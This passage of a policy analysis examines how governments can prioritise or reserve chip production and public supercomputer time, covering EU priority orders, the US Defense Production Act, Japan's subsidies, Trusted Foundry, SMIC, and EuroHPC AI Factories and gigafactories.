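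The order must be placed at a "fair and reasonable" price. According to the recitals, the Commission may base that price on average market prices over recent years, giving reasons for any increase. In a shortage, this could be far less than other customers would pay. American suppliers are better protected because they can charge as much for a rated order as for a comparable ordinary one.

### Contract claims and penalties

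The chipmaker is protected from other customers' contract claims only for delays that were necessary to comply with the priority order. If the order takes up 10% of a factory's monthly output but the company postpones 30% of its deliveries, customers can still claim for the delays the order didn't require. The recitals advise chipmakers to allow for such orders in their contracts.

If a company refuses, intentionally or through gross negligence, the Commission can impose a penalty for every working day it holds out. The maximum is 1.5% of the company's daily turnover. For a company that turns over €10 million a day, the calculation is:

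€10,000,000 × 0.015 = €150,000 per working day

Four weeks of refusal would cost the company up to €3 million. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is 0.5%. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty. In setting the limit, the draft cites the article on common purchasing instead of the one on priority orders. Lawmakers will presumably correct this slip, since the 2023 Act cites the right article.

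The maximum penalty may not outweigh a large gap in prices. If the same company received an order for a million chips at €10 each, the average price of recent years, while other buyers were offering €20, compliance would cost it €10 million in revenue. The penalties would take 67 working days, more than three months, to reach that amount. The company's relations with the governments that subsidise it may matter more to it than the fine.

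Because of its size, Nvidia could face penalties of millions of dollars a day, but only if it first became legally required to accept priority orders.

### Buying together

Common purchasing (Article 43) is the only emergency tool that could bring in chips from outside the EU. Two or more member states can ask the Commission to buy chips for critical sectors on their behalf, and others can join. The Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The participating governments decide how to use or resell the chips. Freshfields compares the arrangement to the EU's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines.

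The Commission may also finance production or development "in exchange for a priority right to the result". For example, it could help pay for a memory production line in South Korea and receive a share of the output first, if the manufacturer agreed. The deal could be expensive, because SK Hynix, for one, has little uncommitted output left before 2030. Negotiations would also begin only after the Council declared a crisis, when sellers have the most bargaining power.

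### Could an AI developer qualify?

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) lists 13 critical sectors, and AI is not one of them. "Datacentres, cloud and AI" is on a separate list of industries that use chips. That list matters for monitoring and risk planning, but it does not entitle anyone to a priority order, including a European AI developer that cannot get enough accelerators to train its next model.

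"Digital infrastructure", one of the 13 critical sectors, is more promising for AI developers. The sector list follows a 2022 EU directive on critical entities, which counts cloud and data-centre providers as digital infrastructure. A developer that runs its own cloud service might therefore qualify, while one that only trains models probably would not.

Another obstacle is the definition of a "user of semiconductors", which covers companies that produce products containing chips. A server manufacturer clearly fits this definition, but an AI developer may not, because it makes software. More likely, a server manufacturer would receive the priority chips because it supplies a cloud company. The developer could then rent the servers from the cloud company, but nothing in the proposal would oblige that company to choose the developer over its other customers.

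The developer could instead argue that it supplies a critical sector itself. This argument is fairly strong if hospitals rely on its software to read scans and it can no longer get enough chips to keep the service running. The chips have to be relevant to a "crucial function" of the sector, and reading scans plausibly is one. Training a larger general-purpose model is much harder to describe that way, even if hospitals might use the model one day. A developer working for a defence ministry would have a better case, and a separate 2025 regulation on defence supply also lets the Commission issue priority orders in that sector.

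The EU's crisis powers could therefore help keep existing AI services running, but they are poorly suited to helping a company train frontier models. They also cover only chips and the products and materials used to make them, so the Commission could not order a cloud company to provide GPU-hours, though a US agency plausibly could.

### What the orders could achieve

An AI developer that qualified would still need a manufacturer in the EU that could make its chips. The Commission's estimate that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, so it leaves out foreign-owned factories in Europe, which could also receive orders. But for AI chips and other leading-edge products, the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia.

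The EU is stronger in power electronics, microcontrollers, sensors and photonics (chips that work with light). Priority orders for these could help a grid operator replace failed equipment or a manufacturer keep making medical devices. They could also relieve shortages of some data-centre parts, such as power components, but not of AI accelerators.

Freshfields illustrates the crisis test with a war, blockade or natural disaster that stops production at the dominant maker of leading-edge chips. It thinks this could arguably meet both conditions, because defence and digital infrastructure depend on those chips. But priority orders would help least in this kind of crisis, since no factory in the EU could replace the missing output.

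The memory shortage of 2026 raises the same difficulty, because the EU has no memory production of its own and the European Commission would have nobody to send a priority order to. The Commission reports that manufacturers have moved capacity from standard memory to high-bandwidth memory for AI, which has left European industries with "severe allocation shortages". If the shortage became bad enough to count as a crisis, and the EU had a producer to receive orders, they would probably help companies that have lost supply because of the AI boom, such as suppliers of telecoms or medical equipment.

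Europe's greatest strength in the chip supply chain is manufacturing equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers. Equipment makers can seek recognised status under both the 2023 Act and the proposal, but priority orders cover chips, "intermediate products" and materials. A lithography machine is a tool for making chips and not obviously an intermediate product, so the Commission probably could not use these orders to decide which foundry receives a machine first.

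New factories would make the powers more useful. The Commission wants a leading-edge plant, which would cost €20 billion to €40 billion, and a memory plant, which would probably cost €15 billion to €30 billion. As strategic projects, both would have to accept priority orders. But the 2023 Act, which was meant to help double Europe's share of the world market to 20% by 2030, has had mixed results, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The leading-edge plant is also years from even pilot production, so for some time the Commission will have very few advanced chips to redirect.

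### How the EU's powers compare with US law

The EU designed its priority orders for rare emergencies, while US agencies use rated orders in everyday procurement.

| | European Union (2023 Act and proposal) | United States (Title I of the Defense Production Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A semiconductor crisis that meets both conditions; orders only as a last resort | The president considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence; no declared emergency needed |
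| Who decides | The Council activates the crisis stage on a Commission proposal; the Commission issues each order | The president, acting through departments such as Defense, Energy and Commerce |
| Who must obey | Recognised projects, companies that accepted the duty with public support, and some companies that face a foreign priority order | Any capable supplier in the United States, with limited grounds for refusal |
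| Who benefits | Companies in critical sectors, and their suppliers, that could not protect themselves from the shortage | Mainly the government and its contractors; potentially anyone whose order the president thinks promotes national defence |

The American system also reaches further down the supply chain, because companies must pass a rating on to their own suppliers. Neither EU text contains such a rule. If a recognised factory lacked a chemical it needed for a priority-rated order, the Commission would have to issue a separate order to the chemical's producer, and could do so only if that producer also had a duty to accept such orders.

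The two systems could conflict within one company. If an American chipmaker received a rated order at home that also bound its subsidiary in Germany, the subsidiary would have to tell the Commission. If the American order seriously affected critical sectors in the EU during a crisis, the Commission could respond with its own priority order, even if the subsidiary had no recognised status and had never taken a subsidy. Each side's law protects a company that breaks its contracts to comply, but neither settles which government's order the factory should fill first.

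## How can a state reserve production in a chip factory?

Priority orders change the sequence in which a factory fills existing orders. A government that knows years ahead what it will need can instead reserve a stated share of a factory's future output before placing any orders. If the factory expands to meet the reservation, other customers don't have to wait longer for their chips. But if the government's orders never arrive, someone has to pay for the idle machines.

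Governments can reserve capacity through five legal arrangements. The table starts with the one that leaves the factory's owner the most freedom and ends with government ownership.

| Form | What the government gets | Who pays for idle capacity | How the government enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid capacity contract | A number of wafers, or a share of output, for a set period | The buyer, through a deposit or minimum payment | It sues for damages or reclaims its deposit |
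| Supply duty attached to a subsidy | A promise to keep producing, to expand in a shortage or to accept certain orders | The company, which the subsidy compensates in advance | It withholds or reclaims the money |
| Standing programme with an approved fab | Continuing access to certain processes under security rules | The government, if it guaranteed a minimum payment | It relies on the contract and can decline to renew it |
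| Statutory set-aside | Capacity kept free for orders that have not arrived | Mostly the company | It seeks an injunction or a criminal penalty |
| State ownership | Whatever the government decides to make | The taxpayer | It instructs the managers |

### Contracts, and how Nvidia uses them

If a ministry reserves 1,000 wafers a month at an assumed price of $20,000 each but orders only 600, under a "take or pay" contract it still owes the foundry $20 million for the month, including $8 million for the 400 wafers it didn't order. Without that clause, the foundry would bear the loss, so it would have good reason to promise the same wafers to another customer as well.

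Large chip designers make far larger commitments of this kind than any ministry. Nvidia (2026) reported $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments in late July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. About $267 billion of this falls due by January 2029. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the increase was "primarily for memory procurement" (Jon Peddie Research, 2026).

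Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these commitments before it places firm orders. The commitments cover future generations of its products as well as current ones. In October 2025 Nvidia had prepaid only $3.5 billion for supply and capacity, while its commitments stood at $50.3 billion, according to an anonymous summary of its filing in *Wiki/Primary documents*.

The buyer still risks losing money if it cannot sell the chips. When the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it no longer needed, according to the same summary. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, it took a further $0.4 billion charge on the newer H200. The US government had licensed some sales of that chip to China, but the Chinese government restricted them.

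A ministry could sign the same kind of contract without any special legal power, but it would have less flexibility than Nvidia, which can move reserved memory from one product to the next and sell those products to many customers. A ministry that reserves wafers for one laboratory's computer has neither option unless its contract lets it resell the wafers.

### What Japan asks for in return for subsidies

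Japan requires chipmakers to accept production duties before they receive a subsidy. Under criteria listed by JETRO (2022), the government's trade and investment agency, a company must produce continuously for a set period and contribute to stable domestic production, for example by expanding capacity when supply is tight. It must also have a system for managing technical information. The required production period is about ten years, according to SMM's *Nikkei: Japanese chip subsidies require ten-year commitments* (2022).

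In exchange, the state pays up to half the cost, from a fund of 2.17 trillion yen described in NEDO's *Specified Semiconductor Funding Program*. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, records an award of 476 billion yen in June 2022 for TSMC's first plant in Japan. In February 2024 the economy ministry, METI, promised up to 732 billion yen for a second TSMC plant and up to 150 billion yen for a memory project by Kioxia and Western Digital.

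These duties keep a factory running in Japan but don't determine who gets the chips. A company could meet the listed criteria while exporting much of its output. It must also keep producing through a slump, and the subsidy compensates it for bearing the cost of weak demand. The obvious sanction for stopping early is to reclaim the grant. None of the ten-year periods has ended yet, so it is too soon to know how firmly the ministry would enforce these duties.

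The award most relevant to AI is probably the one for Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima. The ministry offered up to 536 billion yen in September 2025, with a particular focus on high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce's *Japan Pledged JPY 536 Billion to Micron, Escalating Global Semiconductor Subsidy Race* (2025). Under the plan METI approved in 2024, the second TSMC plant was to use 6- and 12-nanometre processes, which are older than those used for leading accelerators.

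### Secure Enclave and other US grants

The US grant that comes closest to a reservation is Secure Enclave, an award to Intel of up to $3 billion in September 2024. Intel (2024) said it was meant to expand the trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the US government. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Pentagon oversees the programme, which is meant to create production capability for specifically military needs. Both sources describe a capability but give no number of wafers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a production line, if any, Intel must keep free.

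Agencies argued over who should be responsible for the programme, according to Fortune (2024). Congress required the money to come from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Intel's military grant therefore came partly at the expense of its main commercial award under the Act, which supports investment at its sites. That award fell from a preliminary $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion, and Intel attributed the cut to Congress's requirement.

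The results so far are modest. In July 2026 Intel completed a defence-backed prototype programme tied to 18A, its advanced manufacturing process (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A only in November, without naming it (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Outside customers matter to the Pentagon because they share the cost of running the fab and give Intel a reason to keep improving the process.

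An American grant needs a supply clause less than a European one does, because rated orders already reach fabs that took no public money.

### Twenty years of the Trusted Foundry

The longest-running reservation is the Trusted Foundry programme. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) hired IBM to make chips for weapons and secure communications. The contract was "take or pay", with ten one-year options that ran through fiscal year 2013, according to the Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008). Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for an agreed minimum even if it orders less.

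The Pentagon's share was about $42 million a year. Roughly 60% of that paid for chips, and the rest went on intellectual property, security upgrades and vetting other suppliers. In fiscal year 2006 the programme provided more than 150 different chips and over 10,000 wafers of production parts.

The contract gave the government access to IBM's processes under strict security. But Mak, testifying for Congress's auditor, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had planned only for tampering and leaks, not for the danger of relying on one supplier (Mak (2015), *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*). In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with a foreign owner. The Pentagon had accredited 63 other suppliers, 15 of them with chip factories, but none offered leading-edge processes that met its needs. In October 2015, three months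 after the sale closed, Mak reported that there were still no near-term alternatives.

The government kept its access. The sale triggered a review by the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, and GlobalFoundries formed a separate US subsidiary under a special security agreement, according to the Potomac Institute's *TSFA Exec Summary*. The Pentagon then transferred IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries.

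A second gap opened in August 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process because of rising costs and a doubtful return. That left the Pentagon with secure access only down to 14 nanometres, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*. Michael Fritze of the Potomac Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that military demand was "maybe 1% or 2%" of big foundries' total, too little to give the government any leverage. The government's contract covered only the processes GlobalFoundries chose to offer and did not let it require the company to develop the next one.

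GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a third ten-year contract on similar lines, with a ceiling of $3.1 billion and an initial Pentagon award of $17.3 million. The ceiling limits what the government may spend but does not commit it to spending that much, and the announcement mentions no minimum payment. GlobalFoundries may therefore carry more of the risk of idle capacity than one might assume from the $3.1 billion figure. The Pentagon's Trusted Access Program Office, which manages the contract, has yearly options through 2033 and accepts only users with a government sponsor. IBM remains involved through a related contract with a ceiling of $576 million, which pays it to help create a "Trusted" enclave in a commercial manufacturing environment, according to AFCEA's *Department of Defense Contracts Semiconductors*.

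The arrangement has continued to work after a change of owner for secure military chips, many of which use older technology. It is a poor model for AI accelerators, because the approved fab did not develop the manufacturing processes they need.

### Set-asides and state-owned fabs

A set-aside under the Defense Production Act would not require the supplier's consent. If the Commerce Department told an Arizona fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month to reserve 5% of them, the government would pay for the wafers it ordered, and the company would apparently bear the cost of any reserved wafers the government did not order.

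A government that owns its fab avoids these disputes but must pay the entire cost. Before the Trusted Foundry existed, the NSA had its own fab, built at Fort Meade, Maryland, in 1990. By 2005, upgrading it to make the agency's next generation of chips would have cost $1.7 billion, which the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) called "beyond NSA's means". According to the same document, the NSA was to match the Pentagon's spending on the IBM contract, for a combined total of about $84 million a year. At that rate, $1.7 billion would have paid for about 20 years of IBM's services. The NSA eventually closed its fab.

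The US government owns a stake in Intel, but shareholders have no automatic claim on a company's wafers.

### What is known about China

Chinese officials have reportedly gone further than American or European ones in steering the output of an AI chip factory, but the public evidence is thin. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had begun intervening in how SMIC, China's largest foundry, distributes its chips. The authorities were "trying to give priority" to Huawei, which uses SMIC's technology to make AI chips, according to unnamed people cited in a version of the article carried by Magzter.

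TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) puts it more strongly, saying that officials are rationing SMIC's output and directing it to Huawei. But TrendForce was summarising the Journal's report, so it doesn't independently confirm it. No Chinese agency appears to have published an order. Officials may have used a legal power or pressured SMIC informally. It isn't clear how much capacity Huawei gained or whether anyone compensated the customers who lost it.

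Beijing had also reportedly ordered state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips, which would increase demand for the same scarce capacity. The Journal's sources said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had delayed a model earlier in the year because it lacked chips. A developer with a lower place in SMIC's queue might face similar delays.

### What 1,000 wafers a month would produce

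A ministry that reserved 1,000 wafers a month would receive slightly more wafers than the Trusted Foundry delivered in fiscal year 2006. Estimating how many accelerators it could make from them requires three assumptions, which are plausible round numbers and not a manufacturer's data.

- **Each wafer holds 60 large dies**, the individual chips cut from it. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The largest die that a standard lithography machine prints in one exposure is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Simple division gives 82 dies, but the round edge wastes space for about 22 of them.
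- **70% of the dies are usable.** Manufacturers rarely publish this figure, called the yield.
- **Each accelerator needs two dies**, as in Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The calculation is then:

1,000 wafers × 60 dies = 60,000 dies

60,000 × 0.70 = 42,000 usable dies

42,000 ÷ 2 = 21,000 accelerators a month

The yield makes a large difference. At 50% the same wafers would produce 15,000 accelerators, and at 90% they would produce 27,000.

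Running 21,000 accelerators for a month provides about 15 million GPU-hours. Even if they were only as fast as Nvidia's H100, the accelerators could finish a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in under five months. Over a year, the reservation would yield 252,000 accelerators, a significant number even for a frontier developer.

### Why wafers alone are not enough

The ministry would get those accelerators only if it also secured memory and packaging. If each accelerator carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 21,000 of them need 168,000 stacks a month. They also need space on TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines. The scarcest part sets the limit:

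| What the ministry has secured each month | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|
| 1,000 wafers, 168,000 memory stacks, packaging for 21,000 | 21,000 |
| 1,000 wafers, 168,000 memory stacks, packaging for 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 wafers, 40,000 memory stacks, packaging for 21,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 wafers and nothing else | 0 |

If the ministry could get only 40,000 memory stacks, it would have to store the processors for 16,000 accelerators while newer designs overtook them. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would also have to keep paying for more processors. This is a realistic danger because so much of the world's memory is already promised to other buyers.

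Nvidia avoids the problem by reserving every part it needs. A ministry could do the same, but it would have to negotiate with several companies in several countries and coordinate their delivery dates. It would probably do better to reserve finished accelerators from a designer that already holds those contracts. The designer would then bear the risk of a missing part, but the ministry would have to trust the designer to treat the order as well as those from its largest customers.

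### From a reservation to a working chip

Even on an existing line, an advanced wafer takes months to process. Workers then have to package and test the chips, build them into servers and install the servers in a data centre with enough power.

New capacity takes much longer. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, would expand the production it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times its current level. Kinsus makes substrates, the small boards that connect a chip package to the rest of the computer. Substrates are much simpler than processors, and Kinsus is expanding at a site it already has. Even so, it expects to start the added production in the second half of 2027 and complete the expansion in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement.

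The reservation also has to name a manufacturing process, because engineers design each chip for a particular process at a particular foundry. Flex Logix, an American chip-design firm, had its products made on TSMC's 16-nanometre process. When Boeing wanted the technology from a US fab, Flex Logix had to adapt it to GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process, Semiconductor Engineering reported. A single foundry can also offer variants of a process. Intel's first outside customer signed up for 18A-P, a version of 18A.

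Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems use chips made on TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre processes. If a ministry reserved 1,000 wafers a month on Intel's 18A process, it could not use them to make those chips unless Nvidia redesigned the chips for Intel. For a long reservation, the ministry would also want the right to move to a newer process, or it could end up paying for wafers that nobody needs.

A government that reserves wafers also needs a chip design. A foundry cannot make Nvidia's processors for a government without Nvidia's permission. The government would have to license a design, contract with a designer for finished accelerators, or develop its own design, which takes years and a large engineering team.

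### When the fab is in another country

Most leading-edge chips are made in Taiwan, where neither the US government nor the EU can order companies to make chips for them. A foreign government with a contract for TSMC's wafers is legally a customer like any other. If TSMC failed to deliver, the government could claim damages or ask for its deposit back, but in a shortage the money might not buy replacements.

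The foundry also has to obey its own government. On June 14, 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025), so Taiwan's government decides whether Taiwanese companies may supply them. In a severe crisis, it could also restrict exports to other customers, including governments that had paid in advance. Those governments could then only turn to diplomacy, by offering Taiwan something it wanted or appealing to an existing understanding about supply.

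A government's power over a fab depends more on where the fab is than on who owns it. GlobalFoundries has a foreign owner, but its fabs in Vermont and New York are subject to US law, so the US government could set security terms when the company bought them and can still send them rated orders. Japan has paid TSMC to build fabs in Japan, which gives the Japanese government similar leverage over those fabs but none over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

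## Who gets time on publicly funded computers?

A government that owns a supercomputer can choose its users, set the price and limit how long each has access, without needing a priority order or a wafer reservation. However, it can only allocate time on the machines it has bought.

The EU runs one of the largest schemes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and nearly 40 countries to buy supercomputers. It has chosen 19 sites as AI Factories, which pair a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) puts the fleet at 30,324 GPUs in January, with another 27,104 on the way. If all the GPUs in the January fleet were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and were used for nothing else, one training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take over three months. Most are older and slower, so it would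 take much longer.

### Three routes for companies

Companies can apply for AI computing time in three ways. The allocation sizes below come mainly from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, Czech slides from late 2025 by the National Competence Centre in HPC.

| Route | GPU-hours | Length of grant | How EuroHPC chooses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | Arrival order | 2 working days |
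| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | Arrival order | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | Experts judge innovation and impact | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

Playground is for beginners. Staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the project can run on the machine, but EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) rules out competitive selection. Fast Lane works the same way for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, the official page for the call, still listed the same 50,000-hour limit and four-day target.

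Large Scale normally has two cut-off dates a month. In 2026 there were none between July 31 and September 15, so a company that just missed the July date could have waited two months for an answer.

The upper limit for Large Scale depends on the machine. The Czech slides give 2.4 million GPU-hours. The 2026 call, as copied in Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, allows up to 4,644,864 on MareNostrum 5 in Spain, but also limits each project there to 339,000 a month. Over the longest possible grant, that comes to:

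339,000 × 12 = 4,068,000 GPU-hours

A company that asked for the full 4.6 million would need almost 14 months to use them, and its grant would end after 12.

All three routes are free for startups and other small and medium-sized companies, while larger companies can pay for what they use, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a page from the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. Applicants don't have to be in the EU. For EuroHPC's older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* lists more than 40 eligible countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Israel, Türkiye and Tunisia. In return for access, users generally have to acknowledge the help in their publications, contribute to publicity events and write a final report.

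### How much time industry can have, and who goes first

EuroHPC controls only part of each machine's time, because the host country pays for the rest of the machine and keeps a matching share. EuroHPC set aside up to 30% of its own share for the three industrial routes and up to 25% for scientific AI projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025).

JUPITER in Germany, the largest of the machines, is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s. If EuroHPC controls half of a machine that size, the most that industry can have is:

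24,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3,600 accelerators

Over a year, 3,600 accelerators provide about 31.5 million GPU-hours, enough for 630 Fast Lane grants of the maximum size or 13 Large Scale grants of 2.4 million GPU-hours each. A few large grants could therefore use up time that would otherwise serve hundreds of small companies.

Under the 2025 policy, companies that had won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's startup fund, skipped the evaluation and had priority for computing time. Research projects with EU funding had the same advantage in the scientific AI route.

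The host country's share of computing time is harder to give to companies for free than EuroHPC's. Under EU state-aid rules, free computing time for selected companies can count as a subsidy that distorts competition. An EU act exempts EuroHPC's half, but each country has to find its own legal basis for the other half. Poland had not found one when the think tank Interface interviewed the coordinator of GAIA, the AI Factory in Kraków, for *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026). The coordinator expected other countries to face the same question.

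### What a grant can train

A Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 accelerators continuously for three months (about 2,184 hours). At the H100 rate used earlier, about 1.4×10^18 operations per GPU-hour, it provides about 7×10^22 operations.

A common rule of thumb turns this into a model size. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text):

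operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Grant | Accelerators running continuously | Operations | A model it could train in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 2 | 7×10^21 | 1 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens |
| 50,000 over 3 months | 23 | 7×10^22 | 8 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| 2.4 million over 12 months | 274 | 3.5×10^24 | 70 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens |
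| 4.07 million over 12 months | 464 | 5.9×10^24 | 70 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |

Even the small models in the table would be trained on little data by current standards. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, ten times what a Fast Lane grant allows.

How much computing a GPU-hour provides also depends on the chip. Leonardo, EuroHPC's machine in Italy, mostly uses Nvidia's A100, which has about a third of the H100's rated speed for this work, so the same 50,000 GPU-hours there provide only about 2×10^22 operations.

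Small grants are much better suited to adapting models that others have trained. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens, such as a hospital's own medical texts, takes about 4×10^20 operations, or 300 GPU-hours at the H100 rate. A Playground grant would cover that and leave plenty of time for failed attempts.

The largest awards with published figures came from a 2024 competition rather than the Large Scale route. Four startups shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo and €1 million in prize money, according to LUMI. EuroHPC later added time on MareNostrum 5, and the fifth-placed company, Multiverse Computing of Spain, received 800,000 hours, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

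One of the four, Tilde of Latvia, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in 2025. Training it on about 2 trillion tokens took roughly 3.6×10^23 operations. An equal share of the prize, 2 million GPU-hours, would have provided eight times as many operations at the H100 rate. LUMI's older AMD chips probably explain much of the difference, and any project also loses time to tests and crashed runs. The theoretical models in the table are therefore optimistic.

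None of these grants is large enough to train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company would need about three grants of 2.4 million GPU-hours to reach that threshold, and 29 to reach California's threshold for frontier models.

### Waiting, idle time and results

Even after a quick decision, a project may not start quickly. According to the copy of the Large Scale call on Granted, MareNostrum and LUMI's accelerator section closed to new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand", so applicants had to choose another machine. CSC, the Finnish centre that runs LUMI, also reports consistently high demand for its GPUs and says nearly 7,000 users have consumed 140 million GPU-hours.

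Scientists usually wait longer than companies. In 2026, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, the scientific AI route had six deadlines, with a decision a month after each. Regular Access, which serves other large projects, had two deadlines, and decisions took up to four months. A physicist who finished a proposal on September 5 would have missed the second deadline by a day. If the next deadline is again at the end of March, the decision could come in late July 2027, almost 11 months after the proposal was ready.

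The industrial routes are fast enough for the startups that Interface interviewed. One founder wanted a decision within "two, three, four weeks at most". Interface interviewed ten people, including startup founders, researchers and an AI Factory coordinator, and half of them worried that bureaucracy would slow access down. This was a small study in Poland, where neither AI Factory was operating yet, so the interviews only show what people expected.

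Using the computer time well is also harder than winning it. *AI Factories* (2025), a paper on the divide between supercomputers and commercial clouds, notes that supercomputers usually give users direct access to the hardware through specialist tools. Cloud companies offer ready-made services that AI developers can use without knowing how the machine works. Six of Interface's ten interviewees also named data as a basic bottleneck. If a startup spends the first two months of a three-month grant preparing its data, it has only one month left to train its model.

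EuroHPC's headline figures don't show how often this happens. By January 2026 it had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. (A node is one server, often with several GPUs.) That total includes time on machines without GPUs. It doesn't show how much of the awarded time went unused or how many applicants EuroHPC turned away. Interface's interviews also produced no evidence on how demand compares with capacity.

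To judge the results, EuroHPC would also need to know what would have happened without the grants. A startup that trains a good model with free computing time might have rented the accelerators anyway. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Granted's estimates, a full Fast Lane grant is worth $150,000 and a grant of 2.4 million hours $7.2 million, so even companies that could afford to pay have a good reason to apply.

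### Gigafactories: buying time instead of machines

The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be large enough for frontier training. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) requires the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100s for a moderate-sized site and 100,000 for a large one, or three to four times JUPITER's capacity. Each site would cost €4 billion to €5 billion.

Private groups would build and own the EU's AI gigafactories. The EU and the participating states would promise to buy part of the computing time, a purchase commitment like those governments use to get factories built. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European think tank, the EU's promise cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. The participating states must promise at least as much as the EU.

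The tender has two parts, called lots. The amounts below are from Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Final size, compared with the largest AI Factory | 3 times | 4 times |

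The first phase totals €1 billion of EU money and the second €4 billion. The second amount depends on the EU's post-2027 budget, which the member states and the Parliament have yet to agree on. Without that money, the EU might get seven sites no more than one or two times the size of JUPITER.

The public share could still be large. If public bodies bought a quarter of the time on a site with 100,000 accelerators, they would have the equivalent of 25,000 accelerators, or about 219 million GPU-hours a year. That is enough for three training runs at the Californian threshold.

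The EU and participating states may not want to use their computing time to train a frontier model. EuroHPC's amended regulation reserves a share of the EU's time "primarily" for research and innovation by startups and smaller companies, according to Interface. If EuroHPC divided 100 million GPU-hours into Fast Lane grants, it could serve 2,000 companies, but none could train anything close to a frontier model with its grant. Each participating state would decide how to use its own time, according to answers EuroHPC published before the tender. EuroHPC's board would choose the winning bids with help from independent experts, and governments would have no part in the choice.

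The rest of the time would be for sale, and some of it may go to the companies Europe wants to depend on less. Open Future points out that the tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as "anchor customers", whose early contracts help make a site profitable. Bidders that rely on a few such customers would have to explain how they will attract more European ones over time.

The bidding has been slow. EuroHPC opened the tender on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12. In October it moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of early bids may be weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for projects this large tend to submit late. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for Lot 1 again, to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures,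 according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Lot 2 closed on December 3.

At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, has said publicly that it will bid. It wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into one gigafactory, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

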